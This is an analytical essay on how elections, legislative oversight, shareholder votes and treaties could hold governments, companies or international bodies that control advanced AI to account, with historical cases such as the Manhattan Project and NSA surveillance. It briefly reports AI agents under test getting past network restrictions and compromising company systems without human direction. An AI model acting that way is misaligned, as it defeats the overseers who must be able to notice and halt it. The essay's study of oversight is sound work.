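# Elections, shareholder votes, market exit and treaties as ways to hold the owners of advanced AI to account

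## What accountability requires and who might hold decisive AI

Accountability is an arrangement in which others may judge a power-holder by agreed standards, learn what it did, and penalise it. Voters hold a government to account when they vote it out, as do legislators when they question a minister, shareholders when they replace a director, judges when they fine a company, and member states when they cut off an international organisation's funds. Each of these is an accountability channel, a route by which a particular group can judge and penalise an institution. These channels all predate artificial intelligence (AI) and developed around institutions that needed other people, such as taxpayers, soldiers, staff, customers and lenders.

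A government, a company or an international body could come to control AI so capable that rivals cannot match it. That AI could do much of the work for which the institution now depends on other people, so the institution may need them less. An AI holder is any such institution that controls an advanced AI system and decides how to use it. Whether elections, shareholder votes, market exit and treaties could restrain a very powerful AI holder depends on what accountability requires to work.

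### Standards, information and sanctions

The definition above follows *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political theorist Ruth Grant and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane. The paper examines how anyone could restrain bodies such as the World Bank without a global democracy. Under its definition, some people have the right to hold a power-holder to a set of standards, can get the information to judge whether it met them, and can impose sanctions if it did not. Both sides must also broadly accept the standards, and must accept the power-holder's authority to exercise certain powers and the other side's authority to ask questions about them.

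Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides accountability differently, into information, discussion and sanction, and finds all three in clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from their king in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the barons' armed force. Kun is right that the power-holder's chance to explain itself matters. But Grant and Keohane's version has an advantage for AI because it makes the standard a separate requirement. The standards for AI holders are still unsettled and partly hidden, which makes it hard for legislators to judge who has fallen short of them. In August 2026, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the American government and AI companies were working on secret safety measures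 while lawmakers attacked the government's "ad-hoc" strategy.

Sanctions are the part of accountability most often missing. Keohane (2003) gives an extreme case in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*. On paper, Stalin was an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, but a member who demanded an account from him would not have lived long. A milder version is common in AI companies. In *Who Can Say No?*, an essay on who can stop an AI project, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that a decision record makes a company answerable, because somebody must explain the decision, but not accountable, because the explanation may change nothing.

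Accountability works after a decision has been made, whereas a check requires a second party's cooperation before the decision takes effect. Grant and Keohane read the president's veto in the United States Constitution as a check and impeachment as an accountability mechanism. The difference matters for AI because some uses of a very capable system would be irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore reserve the word control for the capacity to detect a problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping it can still change the outcome. A shareholder vote in May cannot stop what a company did the previous August, and it can influence that decision only if the managers who made it were already thinking about the vote.

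Force is also different from accountability. In a draft of their article, Grant and Keohane (2004) show this with the case of Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president. NATO's 1999 war punished Serbia by coercion. The election that Milošević lost and tried to steal was accountability, and so was his later trial in The Hague, but the American pressure on Serbia to hand him over was not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes seriously the possibility that a rival state might sabotage or bomb a data centre because it fears falling behind. By the same reasoning, such an attack may well restrain an AI holder, but it would not hold that holder to account.

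### Answering to those who gave the power, or to those who feel it

People who agree that an institution should be more accountable can still disagree about who should judge it. Grant and Keohane trace this to two models. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they answer to the people their actions affect. The World Bank is quite accountable under the delegation model, because its funders, above all the United States Treasury, have firm control over it. It is much less accountable under the participation model, because poor farmers whose valley is flooded by a dam it financed have very little power over it.

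Each model comes in two variants, according to how much discretion the power-holder has:

- Under delegation, the power-holder may be an agent, who should do what the principal wants, or a trustee, who should perform the duties of an office faithfully even when the result is unpopular. A judge is a trustee.
- Under participation, officials may carry out the public's instructions, as in direct democracy, or a leader may act freely and then ask the public to approve the results, which Grant and Keohane label the populist variant.

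A national election meets all of these requirements, because the voters both grant the power and live under it. People in other countries may also be affected by that power, but they have no vote. In *Accountability in World Politics*, Keohane (2006) distinguishes internal accountability, owed to those who created and fund an organisation, from external accountability, owed to everyone else it affects. He argues that external accountability matters more morally but works much less well.

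The same problem is acute for AI holders. A company's shareholders delegated power to its managers, but a clerk whose job its system takes over, or a foreign citizen whom the system watches, did not. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm gains at outsiders' expense. Yet the participation model is also difficult to apply, because "everyone affected" is not a body that can meet or vote. They point out that if being affected were enough, every buyer of petrol could claim a seat at the oil exporters' cartel. A technology that affects nearly everyone would give nearly everyone a claim, and no institution exists to collect those claims worldwide.

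### Three kinds of holder

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, finds only three candidates for a Western project to build advanced AI: large technology companies, national governments, and a US-led alliance of states. Each has at least a rough counterpart today.

A government can hold AI without building it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a leading state might reassure its rivals, notes that the United States could buy strategically important AI from companies that stay independent, and cites military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of US$200 million. The Pentagon already runs commercial models on classified systems. As Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Anthropic wanted contract terms against certain uses in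 mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply chain risk, and by September had moved about 90% of the classified work to other suppliers. The two sides went to court. The Pentagon is an AI holder too, because it decides what to do with the models that companies train for it.

Companies hold the strongest AI systems today. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to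 hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors improve the information available about the companies, but it is less clear who would impose sanctions. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, found that at most laboratories an outsider could ask, warn or publish but could not stop anything.

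No international body holds frontier AI, so the example here is a proposal. The most concrete is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and so decide most matters alone. But the project would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders to release a model's weights (the numbers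 that make up the trained system), deploy the model, or change the values it should follow.

Forethought acknowledges that many of the specifics of its plan are probably wrong. The plan relies heavily on checks, as distinct from accountability. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each state would keep one part of the encrypted weights, so that America could not take the system for itself. The plan has much less on what the other members could do to America after an abuse.

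### What makes the capability decisive

AI capability is decisive if it gives its holder a lasting advantage that rivals, citizens and owners could not readily overcome. This resembles the older idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes that as the point where the leader can consolidate its lead indefinitely and turn it into lasting global advantage, for instance through cyberweapons that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Those who think this is possible, including the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, believe a lead of a few months might be enough if AI were by then rapidly improving AI.

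*Against racing to AGI* makes a decent argument for doubting that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm an opponent who had only today's systems, but the opponent will probably have systems slightly behind the leader's, and it is far from obvious that a small gap would win a conflict. Much depends on whether each generation of AI speeds up the next by more than the last one did, which nobody knows. At present, the lead certainly doesn't last. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said one reason to buy from several suppliers is that the front-runner changes every month, maybe every week.

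Accountability concerns more than rival states, though, so the definition here also mentions citizens and owners. A government might be unable to dominate another great power and still far outmatch its own population, who own no frontier AI. Shareholders might be unable to control a company even if it has no lead over its competitors. The sceptics' argument about small gaps does not apply in either case, because the gap between the government and its citizens, or between the company and its shareholders, would be large.

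### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, which differ in who judges the power-holder and what penalties they can impose. Four of them rest on delegation. Hierarchical accountability operates inside an organisation, where superiors can dismiss subordinates, narrow their tasks or cut their pay. Supervisory accountability operates between organisations, as when member states restrain the World Bank through its executive board. Under fiscal accountability, whoever provides the money can demand reports or withhold funds, which is how Parliament built its power in seventeenth-century England. Under legal accountability, courts ask whether the power-holder obeyed the law, a much narrower question than whether it acted well.

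Market, peer and reputational accountability rest on participation. Under market accountability, investors sell or demand higher interest and consumers buy elsewhere, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. Under peer accountability, similar organisations assess one another and withdraw cooperation. Greenpeace faced this after it claimed in 1995 that an oil installation Shell meant to sink contained 5,000 tons of oil, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's far lower figure. Reputation plays a part in all the other forms of accountability, but it can also work alone. Keohane's 2003 article gives the example of United States Supreme Court justices, who serve for life and fear neither voters nor pay cuts, but must publish reasons that other lawyers will scrutinise.

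That article listed eight mechanisms, including elections. Grant and Keohane dropped elections in 2005 because no global institution faces them. AI holders mostly operate within national politics, so elections must be added back to the other seven. The table applies those seven to each kind of AI holder. Its supervisory row follows Keohane's 2003 usage, which also covers legislatures and company boards.

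| Mechanism | Government | Company | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A minister or general dismisses the official who misused the system; nobody stands above the head of government | The chief executive dismisses a manager | The head of the body dismisses staff |
| Supervisory | The legislature questions the executive and changes its mandate | The board can replace the chief executive, unless a founder's special shares control the board | Member states vote on its governing board, sometimes subject to a veto |
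| Fiscal | The legislature refuses funds | Funders and government customers withhold money | Members withhold contributions |
| Legal | Courts halt unlawful programmes, if someone learns enough to sue | Courts and regulators impose fines or restrict products | Weak, unless the founding treaty provides a court |
| Market | Bondholders demand higher interest | Shareholders sell, customers leave | Little, unless it sells shares, bonds or services |
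| Peer | Allied governments withhold cooperation | Other AI companies refuse joint work | Other international organisations refuse joint work |
| Reputational | Foreign governments and publics trust it less | Recruits and customers stay away | Members and publics question its right to exist |

Nearly every cell of the typology describes someone withholding something the AI holder needs, so the typology is limited to holders who depend on others. Grant and Keohane rate the constraints on multilateral organisations as strong, contrary to the popular view that such bodies answer to no one, because these organisations depend on others for money and authority. Keohane wrote in 2006 that they are too weak to be arrogant. An international body that alone possessed AGI and earned revenue by selling its services would lack the weakness that made the World Bank controllable, even if it had the same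 legal form, so it would be a mistake to apply the "strong" rating to it.

Grant and Keohane examined the United States during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and concluded that a state with great material resources and a supportive public may be largely immune from outside sanctions, because it depends on neither subsidies nor markets. Keohane later wrote that extremely powerful states seem "virtually immune" if they refuse to be accountable. Kun suspects that people and organisations to whom AI gives great power might also just refuse. So fewer accountability mechanisms work as the power-holder gets stronger, and a holder of decisive AI would be stronger than any that Grant and Keohane considered.

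Keohane does offer one reason for hope. Criticism from abroad can influence politics inside a powerful democracy by giving arguments and moral support to a domestic minority and by worrying others who care about the country's standing. This outside pressure works through domestic channels, so it depends on those channels functioning.

### When the prospect of punishment deters

Although sanctions come after the act, Grant and Keohane note that the anticipation of them may prevent it. A simple inequality shows when this should happen. Let G be what the AI holder gains from an abuse, p the chance that others discover it, q the chance that they punish it once they have, and L the loss that the punishment imposes. The holder has reason to refrain when

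G < p × q × L

The deterrence condition is that the expected loss from an abuse must exceed the gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could gain $10 billion by secretly using its best model to mine customers' confidential files. Outsiders have a 40% chance of finding out, and if they do, there is a 50% chance that a court or the shareholders act, at a cost to the company of $30 billion. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × $30 billion, or $6 billion, so the abuse is profitable. If outside auditors raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the expected loss would be $12 billion, and the abuse would be unprofitable with the same penalty. Without the auditors, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion to have the same effect.

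Decisive AI could make abuse of power harder to deter. A holder who abuses it may gain lasting control of a market or a state. Discovery may become less likely if AI agents do work that once took hundreds of employees, any of whom might have talked, although better AI would also help auditors detect abuse. Punishment becomes less likely when those who would impose it depend on the holder or fear it. The possible loss is also limited, because nobody can take from a company more than it has, or from an official much more than office, property and liberty. When the gain exceeds that limit, even certain discovery and punishment will not deter the holder.

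The inequality also assumes that the holder calculates rationally and is a single decision-maker who bears both the gain and the loss. Real holders act on their own estimate of p, and they may be overconfident about secrecy. An executive may also collect the gain personally and leave the loss to the shareholders.

Accountability has two important functions besides deterrence. One is removal. Voters can remove a leader whom no penalty would have deterred, whether because of fanaticism or incompetence, and the country benefits even if the next leader learns nothing from the example. The other is correcting honest mistakes, where no one was weighing a gain against a penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. No human directed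 the individual steps. A larger fine would have done little to prevent this; somebody needed to notice sooner and have the authority to halt the tests. Harsh penalties can even do damage in such cases. Grant and Keohane suspect that the World Bank, after years of harsh criticism over its big dams, would now be reluctant to build a good one.

### Four tests for a channel

The definition and the inequality together suggest four questions to ask about any accountability channel, whether an election, a shareholder vote or a treaty body.

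Who can invoke a channel largely determines q. Under Magna Carta, four of the twenty-five barons were enough to start the process, while other channels need a majority or the consent of the party under suspicion. Who can invoke a channel also determines whether the people who judge are those who granted the power or those affected by it.

What they can learn is p, and most of that information has to come from the institution itself. Outsiders can sometimes force its release. The Intercept, an American news site, had to bring a freedom-of-information lawsuit to reveal that the Pentagon wanted AI with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The holder may not know either. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

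Accountability also depends on what sanctions people can impose. L matters here, as does the power to remove a leader or order a correction, which L does not capture. Keohane argued in a 2003 article that sanctions often hurt the people who impose them, so people use them less than they might. A customer who depends on a company's AI, for example, would be hurt by leaving it.

A penalty deters less the later it arrives. The company with the auditors faced an expected loss of $12 billion from a $30 billion penalty. If the penalty arrives five years late and the company discounts future losses by 10% a year, the $30 billion is equivalent to only about $18.6 billion on the day of the decision. The expected loss falls to roughly $7.5 billion, and the abuse is profitable again. This assumes that the punishers can still punish the company after five years. If a holder uses those years to put itself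 beyond their reach, q falls to zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

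## Elections and secret government programmes

An election lets millions of citizens remove a government. It takes place on a date known in advance, and each voter has one choice with which to judge everything the government has done. If the government has very capable AI, how well an election holds it to account for using that AI depends heavily on what voters have learned by that date. Secret programmes are hard to hold to account this way, and the United States has run at least two large ones through several national elections.

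### Re-election as a reward

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models a politician who cares only about personal gain. The politician earns a salary in office and can also gain by overpaying contractors in return for favours, and therefore wants more public spending than the public does. Voters respond by setting a spending ceiling and dismissing anyone who exceeds it.

Let M be the most that a politician could extract in a term, A the amount that the voters' ceiling still allows, S the salary, W the pay available outside politics, and d the present value of one unit of income received a term from now. A politician who wants another term stays under the ceiling when

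M − A < d × (M + S − W)

The left side is the income the politician gives up this term. The right side is the extra income from another term, discounted because it comes later. Voters cannot push A down to zero, because a politician who may keep nothing will take everything now and accept defeat. If the salary equals outside pay, the lowest ceiling that works leaves the politician M × (1 − d). At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is roughly 10% of M for a two-year term, 18% for a four-year term and 26% for a six-year term, the terms of an American representative, president and senator. Longer terms weaken the voters' control. Lower salaries do too, because they give the politician less to lose.

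Nothing in the model restrains a politician in a final term, who takes M. This matters a lot in the United States, where the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Barro suggested that a pension or a later party appointment, conditional on good behaviour, might help.

Barro's model assumes that voters can see what the politician does. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) drops that assumption. The incumbent first observes how lucky the circumstances are, then decides how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by luck, and re-elect the incumbent if it reaches a cutoff. If they set the cutoff too high, the incumbent makes no effort and enjoys the benefits of office until voted out, but if they set it too low, the incumbent can reach it with little effort. In the simplest version, where luck is equally likely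 to take any value from 0 to 1, the best cutoff induces effort only when luck exceeds one half, so half the time the incumbent makes no effort and voters elect someone else. As officials' information advantage over voters grows, they can take more for themselves.

Gieczewski and Li's (2023) comment, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, corrects the original paper's mathematics and shows that a constant cutoff is not the voters' best choice. Voters do better with standards that grow more lenient over time, presumably because the prospect of easier standards later makes office more worth keeping now. The correction does not change the information problem.

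A secret programme leaves voters worse off than in Ferejohn's model, where they at least feel the result of what the incumbent does. Citizens whose messages an AI system reads may feel nothing. To apply the deterrence condition from the previous section, suppose that another term is worth 100 to an incumbent who would otherwise win it, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that voters who know of an abuse remove the incumbent 80% of the time. If there is a 90% chance that they find out before the vote, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 64.8, and the election deters any abuse that brings a smaller gain. If secrecy cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the election deters only abuses worth less than 7.2. An incumbent with only an even chance of winning anyway has half as much to lose, so the two figures drop to 32.4 and 3.6.

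Discovery after the vote doesn't affect this calculation unless the incumbent or the party faces another election. Ferejohn treated parties as the players because they outlive their leaders and have a motive to discipline them. But in his model, voters have less control with two parties than with many, because a defeated party in a two-party system can expect to return to office soon.

Even if a secret programme became public, an incumbent could still play voters off against one another. When each voter in Ferejohn's model cares only about a personal share of the benefits, the incumbent needs to satisfy only the majority that demands least. Voters outside that majority lower their demands to get in, and the others undercut them, until everyone demands and receives nothing. Voters can avoid this by judging the incumbent on how the whole country has fared. If a government used AI to watch an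 unpopular minority, its chances of being voted out for it would depend on whether the majority judged it that way.

### Choosing a better sort of leader

Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first printed in 1999, distinguishes between voting to punish poor performance, as in the earlier models, and voting to pick a good type of leader, someone honest and able who shares the voters' aims. The two can conflict. If candidates differ even slightly in quality, a voter who looks ahead will prefer the better one, even if the incumbent's record deserves punishment, so the threat to punish loses its credibility.

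Selecting principled leaders has an advantage when programmes are secret. A leader whose convictions rule out abusing a powerful AI system will refrain even with no election ahead and no risk of discovery, so the final-term problem disappears. But voters must infer those convictions from conduct they can see, and an ambitious leader with bad intentions has strong reason to behave well in public until they can act in secret.

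*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2023) argues that politicians change their policies when voters become better informed, and that the change sometimes makes policy worse or gives voters less evidence about which politicians are good. The paper concerns ordinary politics, but partial disclosure about AI could have the same effects. If an agency had to publish only the number of people its systems flagged, officials could lower that number while the systems did more intrusive things to fewer people. This is a reason to be careful about what a government discloses, but hardly a reason to keep voters uninformed.

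### What voters have punished and rewarded

These models assume that voters respond sensibly to what they know. Natural disasters are a decent test of this, because voters can't blame the government for the weather but can judge how it prepared and responded. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for the 3,141 American counties and their equivalents, but excluded Alaska from the analysis because it does not report votes by county. They compared each county with itself across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for nationwide swings.

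Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a price of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. They detected no gain in votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. Government spending followed the same pattern as the votes, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

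Even among relief programmes, voters rewarded only money paid directly to individuals, not, for instance, money to clear debris from a town. This is a reason to doubt that voters would reward a government for AI safeguards, which prevent harm to people who can't be identified.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think this reading is too hard on voters. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When asked what the government should prioritise, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention still led after respondents had read opposing arguments, and respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had invested in it. Actual ballot measures that funded prevention passed about as often as other measures. The researchers suggest that voters would like to reward prevention but seldom hear about it, whereas relief gets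 television coverage.

The two findings are compatible because the survey supplied information that real voters lack, but they have different implications for whether disclosure would help. Disclosure will change little if voters don't value prevention, but it could do a lot if they value it and don't know who provided it. The ballot measures are fair evidence for the second, more hopeful view. In either case, voters can't reward or punish a programme they never hear about.

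How far back voters remember also matters. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that in American presidential elections voters respond mainly to income growth in the months before the vote and largely ignore the earlier years of the term. They also found that re-elected incumbents did not deliver faster growth afterwards, though they should have if voters were picking out the competent ones. Both results rest on little data, because there have been only twenty presidential elections since the Second World War. The economist Douglas Hibbs fitted the same history with a model in which voters' memory fades by only 5% a quarter, so growth at the start of a four-year term still counts for nearly half as much as growth at the end.

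The disaster data only weakly support the idea that voters have short memories. Healy and Malhotra got much the same results whether they counted three years of spending or only the last year, and concluded that shortsightedness probably did not explain why voters failed to reward preparedness. Achen and Bartels had also reported that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods. In the county data, disaster damage reduced the incumbent party's vote, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

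### The Manhattan Project

In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to press ahead with research on an atomic bomb, and in June 1942 he approved the construction of plants to make its explosive material. The Army took over the project that summer. Voters elected a new Congress on 3 November 1942, a month before physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. By the presidential election of 7 November 1944 the project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The public learned of the project, which had cost about $2 billion, on 6 August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

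Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, came close to finding out about the atomic bomb project. He chaired a committee that looked for waste in war production, and its investigators noticed the enormous works near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building reactors to make plutonium. On 17 June 1943 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Truman by telephone that the site belonged to a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. He soon heard a rumour that the plant was for a new explosive weapon. In March 1944 he asked to send somebody to inspect it, and Stimson refused.

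Eight months later Truman won the vice-presidency on Roosevelt's ticket. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Truman received a full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. Voters had not known the project existed when they elected Roosevelt, who had started it, and Truman, who would decide how to use the bomb.

Most Americans would not have called the project an abuse. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. The electoral penalty would probably have been small even if everyone had known about the project, though people who had just heard that the bomb might end the war were not judging it as they would have in 1942. By the next national election, in November 1946, Roosevelt was dead and voters were angry about prices and strikes. They gave Republicans both houses of Congress for reasons that had very little to do with the bomb.

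Secrecy on this scale was expensive because the government had to build whole towns, and a senator's staff could see the building sites. An agency that runs a commercial AI model on a classified network has no equivalent of the building site at Pasco. The data centre may look like any other, and the sensitive part is what somebody asks the model to do.

### Surveillance after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a second secret programme, which lasted much longer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began to collect some of Americans' international calls and emails without the usual warrants. It also began to gather records of domestic telephone calls in bulk, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long.

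| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2001 | President George W. Bush authorises the programme |
| 5 November 2002 | Midterm elections |
| Autumn 2004 | *The New York Times* has a story on the warrantless wiretapping and holds it after the White House objects |
| 2 November 2004 | Bush wins re-election |
| 16 December 2005 | The *Times* publishes the story |
| May 2006 | *USA Today* reports that the NSA is collecting phone records; a secret court begins to authorise the collection |
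| November 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012 | Four national elections; Barack Obama wins the presidency in 2008 and again in 2012 |
| 5 June 2013 | *The Guardian* publishes a court order for the phone records, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden |
| 4 November 2014 | Midterm elections |
| 2 June 2015 | Obama signs the USA Freedom Act, which ends the bulk collection of phone records that November |

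The government ran the programme through two national elections before the public knew about any of it. A total of six had passed by the time official documents proved that the NSA was collecting ordinary Americans' phone records. Reform came thirteen years and eight months after the programme began.

When the *Times* published the story, it said that it had delayed for a year. Its executive editor, Bill Keller, acknowledged in 2006 that the paper had held a draft before the election. Earlier publication might have changed the outcome, since Bush won by only 2.4 percentage points nationally and by about 118,000 votes in Ohio, the deciding state. But polls in January 2006 found Americans almost evenly divided over the wiretapping, and in 2004 they were also voting on Iraq, terrorism and the economy. The 80% chance of removal in the worked example therefore looks far too high for a case like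 this. If the chance were 10%, even near-certain discovery before the vote would deter only abuses worth less than about 8, which is barely above the limit under secrecy in the original example.

The dates also fit Barro's warning about final terms. The *Times* story appeared thirteen months after Bush's last election, and Snowden's documents seven months after Obama's. Voters could no longer remove either president over what they had just learned. Elections may still have contributed to the reform, because voters could punish the presidents' parties and legislators of both parties faced election in 2014.

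That contribution was indirect and relied heavily on other events. In June 2013, 56% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the phone-records programme was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. By January 2014, after months of further disclosures and argument, 53% disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection. The relevant part of that law was due to expire on 1 June, so legislators had to hold a vote. Without the leak, the lawsuit and the expiry date, public disapproval would have had no obvious way to affect the programme. The intelligence committees of Congress had known of the programme for years, but the law barred their members from telling voters.

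### Classified AI and the 2026 midterms

In 2026, outsiders know the outline of the American government's classified AI work but little of its content. Much of what they know, including which companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks, came out because Anthropic quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it did not report what the model had done.

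Official documents have the same gaps. President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex. The government publishes its total intelligence budget but not how much of it goes to AI. There is no good public evidence that an American agency is secretly training its own frontier model, but this is only mildly reassuring, because voters in 1942 had no evidence of the atomic bomb programme either.

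Veitch (2025), in the legal philosophy paper *Algorithmic A-Legality*, points out that two layers of secrecy can shut citizens out, because governments are reluctant to reveal how they use AI for surveillance and trade secret laws protect the companies that supply it. Veitch also argues that autonomous AI is escaping the categories of law altogether, and that neither democratic nor authoritarian states can hold its power to account. The surveillance case gives some reason to doubt this. Judges had lacked the facts, but once the documents were public, they had no trouble deciding whether officials had acted lawfully. An official who orders an AI system to search private messages is as much a legal person as one who orders a clerk to do it.

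On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. President Trump, who had the most control over the government's use of AI, was not on the ballot and cannot be elected again. In Barro's model, voters cannot control an officeholder who is ineligible for re-election.

AI companies and their investors put a great deal of money into the campaign. Leading the Future, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It had raised about $125 million by the end of that year, and it wanted light national rules in place of differing state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own committees to influence state races.

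Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for the House. It attacked him partly over his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use. A voter who saw only that attack would not have guessed that AI regulation was the reason for the campaign. The policy dispute behind the spending was mostly about how strictly to regulate companies. Classified government uses of AI played a much smaller part, and voters had little information to judge them by.

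Voters do respond to AI when they can see its costs. In November 2025 Georgians replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after bills rose and the challengers campaigned on the power demands of data centres. This fits the pattern in the disaster data, since an electricity bill reaches each household individually in a way that a classified contract does not.

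### People without a vote

Foreigners bear many of the consequences of a powerful state's AI but have no say in who governs that state. Similarly, the people of Hiroshima had no vote in the US presidential election of 1944. The 2015 surveillance reform ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records but left in place the law under which the NSA collects the communications of foreigners abroad. In January 2014, after angry complaints from allied governments, Obama had ordered the agencies to extend some privacy protections to foreigners. But a president can withdraw such an order, and foreigners cannot vote against a president who does.

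Citizens of states without free elections are in a similar position towards their own rulers. China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, allows no opposition party to compete for national power, so more than a billion people cannot dismiss the government that decides how to use AI on them. In Ferejohn's model, voters' leverage comes from the availability of challengers, and Ferejohn noted that one-party states control who may become one. Voters have almost no leverage when the ballot offers no real challenger. Rulers who hold elections could also use AI to manipulate voters or weaken the vote itself.

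Future people cannot vote either, and judging by the record on flood defences, present voters represent them poorly. Once they come of age, some of them will be able to vote out the government and correct an ordinary bad policy. They will not be able to undo a decision that gave lasting control of a decisive AI capability to someone who no longer holds elections.

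## How legislatures oversee secret agencies

Democracies partly make up for voters' ignorance of secret programmes by letting a few legislators see the secrets, question the officials and vote on funding on the public's behalf. Voters have to trust those legislators without seeing the evidence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) points out that even members of Congress outside the specialist committees may know little about how well those committees do their work.

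### The American system

For its first quarter-century, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) answered informally to a handful of senior legislators, who mostly preferred not to ask about its operations. In December 1974, the Hughes–Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations other than intelligence gathering unless the president found each operation important to national security and reported it to Congress. Until then, aides could keep a president's name off an operation so that the president could deny knowing about it.

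The same month, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Senate set up a committee of inquiry under Senator Frank Church. Over fifteen months it documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, the illegal opening of mail and an FBI campaign against Martin Luther King. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House of Representatives did so in July 1977.

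The strictest rules apply to covert action, meaning secret operations that influence events abroad while hiding the American role. They now work as follows:

1. The president signs a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the paperwork may follow within 48 hours, but a finding cannot authorise something already done.
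2. The president reports the finding to both intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts.
3. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, traces this "Gang of Eight" to a law of 1980.
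4. Within 180 days of giving reasons for the restriction, the president must open the finding to all members of the committees or give reasons again, under *50 U.S. Code § 3093* (2016).

Legislators have no veto at any of these steps. They can object in private, refuse money in the next budget or try to change the law. The eight usually cannot consult staff or colleagues. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the eight, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the secret surveillance programme alone.

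The executive has also withheld notice. In January 1986 President Ronald Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran that told the CIA not to inform Congress, and legislators learned of the sales from the press ten months later. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring findings to be in writing and prohibiting retroactive ones.

Other intelligence work needs no finding. Agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" about it, but Just Security's *Good Governance Papers No. 4* observes that the executive often decides on its own what that phrase requires.

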